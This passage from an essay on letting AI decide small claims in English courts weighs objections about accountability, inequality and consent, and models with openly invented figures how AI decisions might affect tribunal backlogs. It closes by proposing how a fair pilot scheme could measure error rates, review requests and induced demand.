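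The best reply is that an AI can now read a person's argument, answer it and change its own conclusion if the argument is good. That may satisfy Fuller, since the argument can affect the result. It may not satisfy Waldron, because a system could respond to everything a person says without respecting them. This hardly matters in the dispute over six piano lessons, where the family might even get a fuller answer from an AI than from a judge with ten cases that day. It matters more to the man accused of lying about a £900 birthday present, who may want another person to look at him before deciding that he is dishonest. The objection seems very strong when a court is deciding whether a child will live with her mother.

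Another objection is that nobody answers for a machine's mistake. The October policy makes judges accountable for the AI material they use, but if an AI decided a case alone, no judge would be accountable for the decision. Lord Reed shares Lord Briggs's unease that a few foreign companies own the technology, and thinks their ownership makes it hard to regulate.

But human judges don't usually face consequences for their mistakes either. A customer who loses because a judge misread the contract can appeal, but she generally can't sue the judge. She mainly needs somebody to correct the decision. The courts could make a named judge responsible for the AI system and for correcting its errors, which would be more than anyone now does when a human judge repeatedly gets a point wrong.

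This objection applies to small claims as much as to serious ones, and perhaps more. Somebody who wrongly loses £80 will probably not appeal, whereas somebody who loses her home has a strong reason to, and a lawyer may take up her case. The same error could therefore keep recurring in small claims despite a right of appeal, as it did in Robodebt.

The objection about inequality also applies directly to low-value claims. The experts Keating and Gosling interviewed warned of a two-tier system of legal help, in which poorer people rely on automated advice while richer people keep human experts. Courts that used AI only for small sums could create the same division, since people with little money rarely have large claims. The division would be worse if people could pay extra for a human hearing.

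Defenders of AI decisions can reply that the present system is unequal too. Someone who can't afford a lawyer, or can't spare a day for a hearing, may get no decision at all, and a cheap AI ruling might be her first real chance of one. A rule based on the size of the claim would also cover the phone company and the parking firm. The courts could reduce the unfairness by charging no more for a human hearing and by testing AI on some wealthy litigants' cases as well. Sir Geoffrey's example of valuing shares in a company would be a good start, because the parties would have lawyers who could find the system's mistakes.

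Members of the public told Keating and Gosling that a free service could be less convenient or polished than a paid one, but should not expose them to more harm. That suggests a sensible limit for the courts, which could offer small claimants a plainer procedure than large ones, but not a system more likely to get their cases wrong.

The last objection is that people who agree to an AI decision because they can't bear to wait haven't chosen freely. A fair reply, whatever the legal test, is that delay already affects many choices that the courts respect. A customer who accepts £600 in mediation instead of holding out for £800 may do so mainly to avoid the wait. An AI option adds to her choices as long as she can still see a judge as soon as she could before.

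That reply works only if the wait for a judge doesn't get longer. A government with a cheap AI alternative would have less reason to pay for judges, and the queue would look less urgent each time a litigant gave up waiting. A published limit on waits for a human hearing would help litigants keep a real choice, provided the government paid for enough judges to meet the limit.

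## Whether AI decisions would shorten the queue

Nobody, including Lord Sales and Lord Briggs, seems to have published an estimate of how much AI decisions would shorten the wait for a judge. A simple example suggests that the effect depends more on how many people use the AI than on how fast it works.

### A court with 28% more claims

Suppose a court receives 100 claims a week that need a judge, and its judges clear 100, so the backlog stays the same size. If claims then rise by 28%, as individual workers' claims recently did in the employment tribunals, but the judges can still clear only 100, the backlog grows by 28 a week. All the figures except the 28% are invented.

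Now suppose the court lets AI decide simple claims if both sides agree. If 40% of the 128 claims are simple, and both sides accept an AI decision in half of those, AI decides 25.6 claims a week, a fifth of the total, leaving 102.4 for the judges. Suppose also that a fifth of the AI's decisions need human review, and that each review takes half as long as an ordinary claim. The reviews then add as much work as about 2.6 ordinary claims a week.

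The judges' weekly work is the number of new claims each week × (1 − a + a × r × e), where a is the share of claims that go to AI, r is the share of those that return for review, and e is the effort a review takes compared with an ordinary claim. With these figures it is 128 × (1 − 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5), or about 105. The judges can decide 100 claims a week, so the backlog still grows by about 5 a week.

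In a year, the backlog would grow by more than 14 weeks of the judges' work without AI, and by less than three weeks with it. The queue for a judge would still get longer, though people who chose AI might have their answer the same day.

To hold the backlog steady, AI would have to take over 28 claims' worth of work a week. Because of the reviews, each claim it decides saves 0.9 of a claim's work, so it would have to decide about 31 a week, or 24% of all claims. If 40% of claims are simple, both sides would have to accept an AI decision in about 61% of the simple ones.

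The court could also make the offer to people who are already waiting. If 4,000 claims were open and a fifth of them went to AI on the same terms, the judges' workload would immediately fall by the equivalent of about 720 claims. If the backlog then grew by 5 claims a week, it would take nearly three years to return to its previous size. A one-off offer could shorten the queue for that long, and the government could use the time to recruit judges or use the shorter queue to justify not recruiting them.

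### Quick decisions may bring in more claims

Some people with a good claim don't sue because they can't face waiting most of a year. More of them would sue if a decision took a day. Economists call this effect induced demand. When a service becomes quicker or cheaper, it attracts new users, who take up some of the freed capacity.

If quick decisions attracted 10% more claims, the court would receive about 141 a week instead of 128. With the other assumptions unchanged, AI would decide 28 of them and the judges would have about 115 claims' worth of work. The backlog would grow by about 15 a week, so the extra claims would cancel nearly half of the relief from using AI.

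That result depends on the new claims being like the old ones, with four out of five going to a judge. If all the new claims went to AI, the backlog would grow by only about 6 claims a week. But a claimant can't choose AI without the defendant's agreement. If a customer sues a shop because she has heard that the court decides in a day, and the shop insists on a judge, her claim joins the queue.

The 10% is a guess, and the best evidence about induced demand concerns easier drafting rather than faster decisions. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found much the same rise in US federal cases without lawyers as other researchers had, but also examined the work those cases created. The cases didn't finish any faster than before. By the second quarter of 2025, the filings, orders and other events that courts recorded in the first 180 days of such cases were 158% above their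 pre-AI average.

Shah and Levy say their data can't establish cause. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that they still blame AI too readily, ignore other influences such as the economy, and rely on unreliable software to detect AI writing. The point about the economy is not very convincing, because the share of cases without lawyers hardly changed during the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The response also objects to treating people without lawyers as a burden. This is a fair objection to counting every claim prompted by AI as a burden, since some of the new claimants would be owed money they would otherwise never have recovered.

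Faster decisions might also prevent some disputes. A shop that expects to lose may defend a claim to put off payment for months. If defending the claim delayed payment by only a day, the shop might pay instead. But this would work only if the shop could not cause a similar delay by refusing to let an AI decide the claim or by asking for a review.

### Which assumptions matter most

The table changes one assumption at a time in the first example, in which the backlog grows by 5 a week.

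| Changed assumption | Weekly growth in the backlog |
|---|---|
| Nobody asks for human review | 2 |
| 44% of AI decisions return for review, instead of 20% | 8 |
| Quick decisions attract 10% more claims | 15 |
| Simple claims take half as much of a judge's time as the average claim | 16 |
| Both sides accept AI in 21% of simple claims, instead of 50% | 18 |
| Judges clear 13% fewer claims | 18 |

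The 21% is the share of small claims in which both parties agreed to attend mediation before it became compulsory, according to the Law Society of Scotland's *Mediation planned for county court claims up to £10,000*. Parties might accept an AI decision more often than mediation because it would definitely end the case, or less often because one side would lose. If they accepted it as rarely as mediation, most of the relief to the queue would disappear.

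The time that simple claims take matters just as much, because the claims that are safest to give to AI may save judges the least time. The first example assumes that a judge spends as long on a claim over six cancelled piano lessons as on an average claim. If simple claims take half as long, the backlog would still grow by 5 a week even if AI decided all of them.

Judges' capacity can also change. Employment tribunals disposed of almost 13% fewer cases in 2025–26 than in the previous year, according to the ARAG analysis that Legal Futures published. A fall of that size would cancel more than half of the relief in the first example. That example also assumes a steady backlog at the start, which is optimistic because the Ministry of Justice says that for two years tribunals as a whole have finished fewer cases than they received.

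The review rate matters less to the queue, but it is the easiest figure to misread. The table's 44% is for personal independence payment, a benefit whose claimants must ask the Department for Work and Pensions to reconsider a decision before they can appeal. In 2025–26, 44% of those whose award didn't change at that stage went on to appeal, and 65% of those who appealed got a better result, according to the IFS's *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?*.

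The extra stage protects the tribunal from a much larger number of appeals without settling more disputes. The IFS found that many people stop after a refusal, and those who are refused and don't appeal make up 30% to 40% of everyone who asks for reconsideration. They may have weaker cases than the people who carry on, but given the 65% success rate, some of them would surely have won. An AI judge could shorten the queue in the same way if people were too tired or discouraged to challenge its wrong decisions.

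Nobody knows how many English small claims are simple enough for AI to decide, how often both sides would accept it, how many losers would ask for a review, how long the reviews would take, or how many new claims would arrive. Only the numbers of claims and trials are known with any confidence. The example therefore can't show whether AI would stop the backlog growing, but it suggests that a voluntary scheme limited to simple claims could easily fail to do so.

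### Reducing the load without an AI judge

In the same imaginary court, the backlog would also stay steady if each claim took judges 22% less time, if 22% of the claims never arrived, or if judges had 28% more time. If AI were deciding a fifth of the claims, as in the first example, a saving of about 5% would be enough. Several modest changes together might therefore keep the backlog steady, which AI adjudication alone would not do.

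A page limit proposed by Sir Colin Birss would reduce how much judges have to read. Rose reported in October that he suggested allowing litigants in person about five pages to explain their case, with as many exhibits as they liked, and said "I propose to do it". One litigant in person had recently filed a 300-page written argument. The Supreme Court and the Court of Appeal already limit documents.

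Such documents may be unusual, though. The Lady Chief Justice, the most senior judge in England and Wales, says in Legal Cheek's *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions* (2026) that many judges find AI-assisted submissions shorter and easier to digest. If she is right, a page limit would save much time in only a few cases. It might also harm someone with a complicated history to explain, such as a worker who says her manager discriminated against her for years. Some litigants would move the excess pages into an exhibit. As Master of the Rolls, Sir Colin is well placed to pursue the idea, but it was still a proposal when he described it.

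Sir Robert Buckland would use costs orders to discourage bad AI-written litigation. According to So, he thinks judges need no new powers, because part 44 of the Civil Procedure Rules already lets them make these orders for unreasonable conduct. He wants courts to warn litigants at the start that they must check their facts and authorities and keep their documents proportionate. He would treat a person who honestly believes a chatbot's mistake differently from one who keeps citing a case after learning that it doesn't exist.

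The warning might do more good than the orders, since a judge has to spend time deciding whether conduct was unreasonable, and an order does little to deter someone with no money. But it could also frighten off a cautious person with a good claim. Costs orders can also help litigants in person. Rose (2026), in *Court allows successful LiPs to recover cost of AI legal research tool*, reports that a High Court judge let the winning side recover its £1,488 subscription. DWF's *AI, litigants in person and the rise of 'legal spam'* (2026) points to civil restraint orders, which stop people who keep bringing hopeless cases from starting claims without a judge's permission. These orders affect very few people, so they would do little about thousands of litigants who each sue once.

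Higher fees would almost certainly reduce the number of claims, as they did in the employment tribunals after 2013. They would do so by keeping out people with little money, whether or not their claims were good, which is why Lord Briggs rejects them. The government isn't using them against AI-written claims either. In July 2026 it raised 170 court and tribunal fees by 2.6% and another 27 by an average of 34%, but did not change the fees for starting a money claim or for a trial, according to *Civil way* (Gold, 2026).

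Sir Geoffrey Vos preferred to settle more disputes before anyone files a claim. CMS's *How AI is reshaping the legal system* (2026) describes his plan for a "Digital Justice System" that would give people reliable advice online, then offer mediation, an ombudsman or a solution suggested by AI. A tenant who learned that her complaint had no legal basis might drop it, and one with a good complaint might get repairs without suing. But better advice could also lead people to discover good claims they had not known about.

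Compulsory mediation gives some idea of how many claims can be settled after they have started. It has applied to new small claims since 22 May 2024. Before then, the courts service's telephone mediation sessions settled about half of the cases that used them, according to HMCTS's *Preparing for the requirement to mediate in small claims* (2024). If both sides agreed to mediate in 21% of claims and half of those settled, voluntary mediation was resolving about one small claim in ten. Compulsory attendance should raise that share, although reluctant parties probably settle less often. The Ministry of Justice accepted that the expected benefits would depend on the settlement rate and on how many claims were suitable or exempt.

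Two years on, Fuller, Allchorne and colleagues (2026), lawyers at DAC Beachcroft, were fairly positive, writing in *Compulsory small claims mediation update* that the sceptics had perhaps been too cautious. The latest court figures must already include some of the benefit, so the courts can't count on gaining that part again. The main danger is that a judge can throw out the case of someone who misses the mediation call, perhaps because they work shifts or don't understand the letter. Sir Geoffrey's wider system is still largely a plan.

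AI help for human judges is closer to happening. HMCTS (2026) says it is exploring AI for transcription, case summaries, search and anonymisation. Rose reported that Sarah Sackman said in September the Ministry of Justice was adopting transcription and summary tools for judges. The Crown Court assistants that David Lammy announced will go through "highly controlled" tests and have no role in decisions, according to Sud.ua's *Judges in the UK Will Get AI Assistants to Prepare Criminal Cases*. They won't directly help with small claims, but if they shorten the criminal queue, there might be more money for the civil courts.

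Lord Briggs thinks this kind of help will save far too little time. Sir Geoffrey was more hopeful in May, when he predicted quicker justice at a more proportionate cost (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, 2026). Neither gave a figure for the time saved. Suppose a judge spends an hour reading a claim, two hours hearing it and an hour writing the decision. If AI halved the reading and writing time, she would save an hour per claim. To keep up with 28% more claims, she would need to save about 53 minutes on each, so the tools would be enough if checking their work took her no more than seven minutes. They would not be nearly enough if claims doubled. Lord Briggs may therefore be right that the tools couldn't cope with a tsunami of claims, but they might still be enough for an increase of the size that employment tribunals have seen.

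Rose reported that the judiciary's pilots have tested how much human checking these tools need. Publishing the results would help to settle the disagreement. AI help doesn't deny anyone access to the courts, but a litigant could lose because a summary left out her best point and the judge didn't notice.

More judges would help with every kind of claim, including those that depend on someone's honesty. The IFS estimated that keeping three tribunal backlogs at their 2020–21 level over the next four years would have required 13% more capacity for social security appeals, 21% more for special educational needs appeals, and 35% more for immigration and asylum appeals. For social security, that meant about 2,500 extra hearing days a year.

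Tribunals could also gain capacity by wasting fewer hearings. In 2024–25, about one in five social security hearings and one in four immigration hearings were adjourned to another day without a decision. Better preparation, such as making sure that departments send their evidence on time, might prevent some of these adjournments. These estimates don't cover the county court, but they suggest that fewer extra judges may be needed than the word "tsunami" implies. The obstacle is money, which Lord Briggs sees little prospect of taxpayers providing.

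### What a fair pilot would measure

A pilot could replace most of the invented figures with real ones. It could begin with a blind comparison of AI and human decisions on the same claims, before any of the AI's decisions count. This stage would probably not need an Act of Parliament. If judges got 10% of claims wrong and the AI 15%, the comparison would need roughly 700 decisions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

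Binding AI decisions would be harder to arrange. There are legal obstacles, and the courts service's policy is that AI may in future assist with parts of judicial decision-making but will not replace judges in final determinations, according to O'Reilly (2026) in *Using artificial intelligence to improve justice services*. A second stage could stay within that policy by having the AI propose a result that binds the parties only if both accept it after reading it. That would show how often people accept an AI's answer, but not how they behave when they lose and the AI's decision is imposed on them.

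If Parliament authorised real AI decisions, the court should choose at random which eligible claims are offered one. It should then compare all the claims that received the offer with all those that didn't. Comparing only the people who accepted with everyone else would be misleading, because two parties who agree to use AI probably have an easier dispute. A third group of claims should go to judges who use AI summaries and drafts. Without that group, the pilot might show that AI decisions are better than the present system, but not that they are better than giving judges AI tools, which would be cheaper and less controversial.

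This design would miss induced demand, because people decide whether to sue before they know which group they will be in. To measure it, the courts could offer and advertise AI decisions in only some parts of the country, then see whether claims rose faster there.

The pilot should record how many losing parties asked for human review and how often the judge changed the result. It should also send a random sample of unchallenged decisions to a judge. If only 5% of losers asked for review but the judge found that 15% of the sampled decisions were wrong, many people who had wrongly lost would not be asking for review. Anyone in the sample who had wrongly lost should get the right result without having to ask for it.

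Time is best measured both in minutes of judges' and staff's work per claim, including reviews, checks and complaints, and in weeks from the claim to the final result. The number of cases that judges finish per day would be a poor measure, because if AI took simpler cases, such as the piano lessons, and left judges with harder ones, such as the £900 birthday present, judges would finish fewer cases a day without working more slowly. The IFS suggests that a similar shift may partly explain why tribunals now finish fewer cases per day than they did in the early 2010s. The cost should include the supplier's charges, security testing and the extra training that Lord Sales thinks human supervisors will need.

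Besides whether people without lawyers won, the pilot should record how much money they received after fees, how many gave up, and whether those facing an opponent with a lawyer did worse than they would have before a judge. It should report separately on disabled people and people who speak little English.

O'Reilly lists principles for the courts service's AI, including that people should be able to understand and contest its outputs. Researchers could test this in a pilot by asking losing parties to explain in their own words why they lost, and by counting how many of those who wanted a review requested one before the deadline.

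Before starting the pilot, the courts should publish its end date and the error rate that would stop it. Someone other than the supplier or the courts service should analyse the results, because both would have reasons to want the system to continue.
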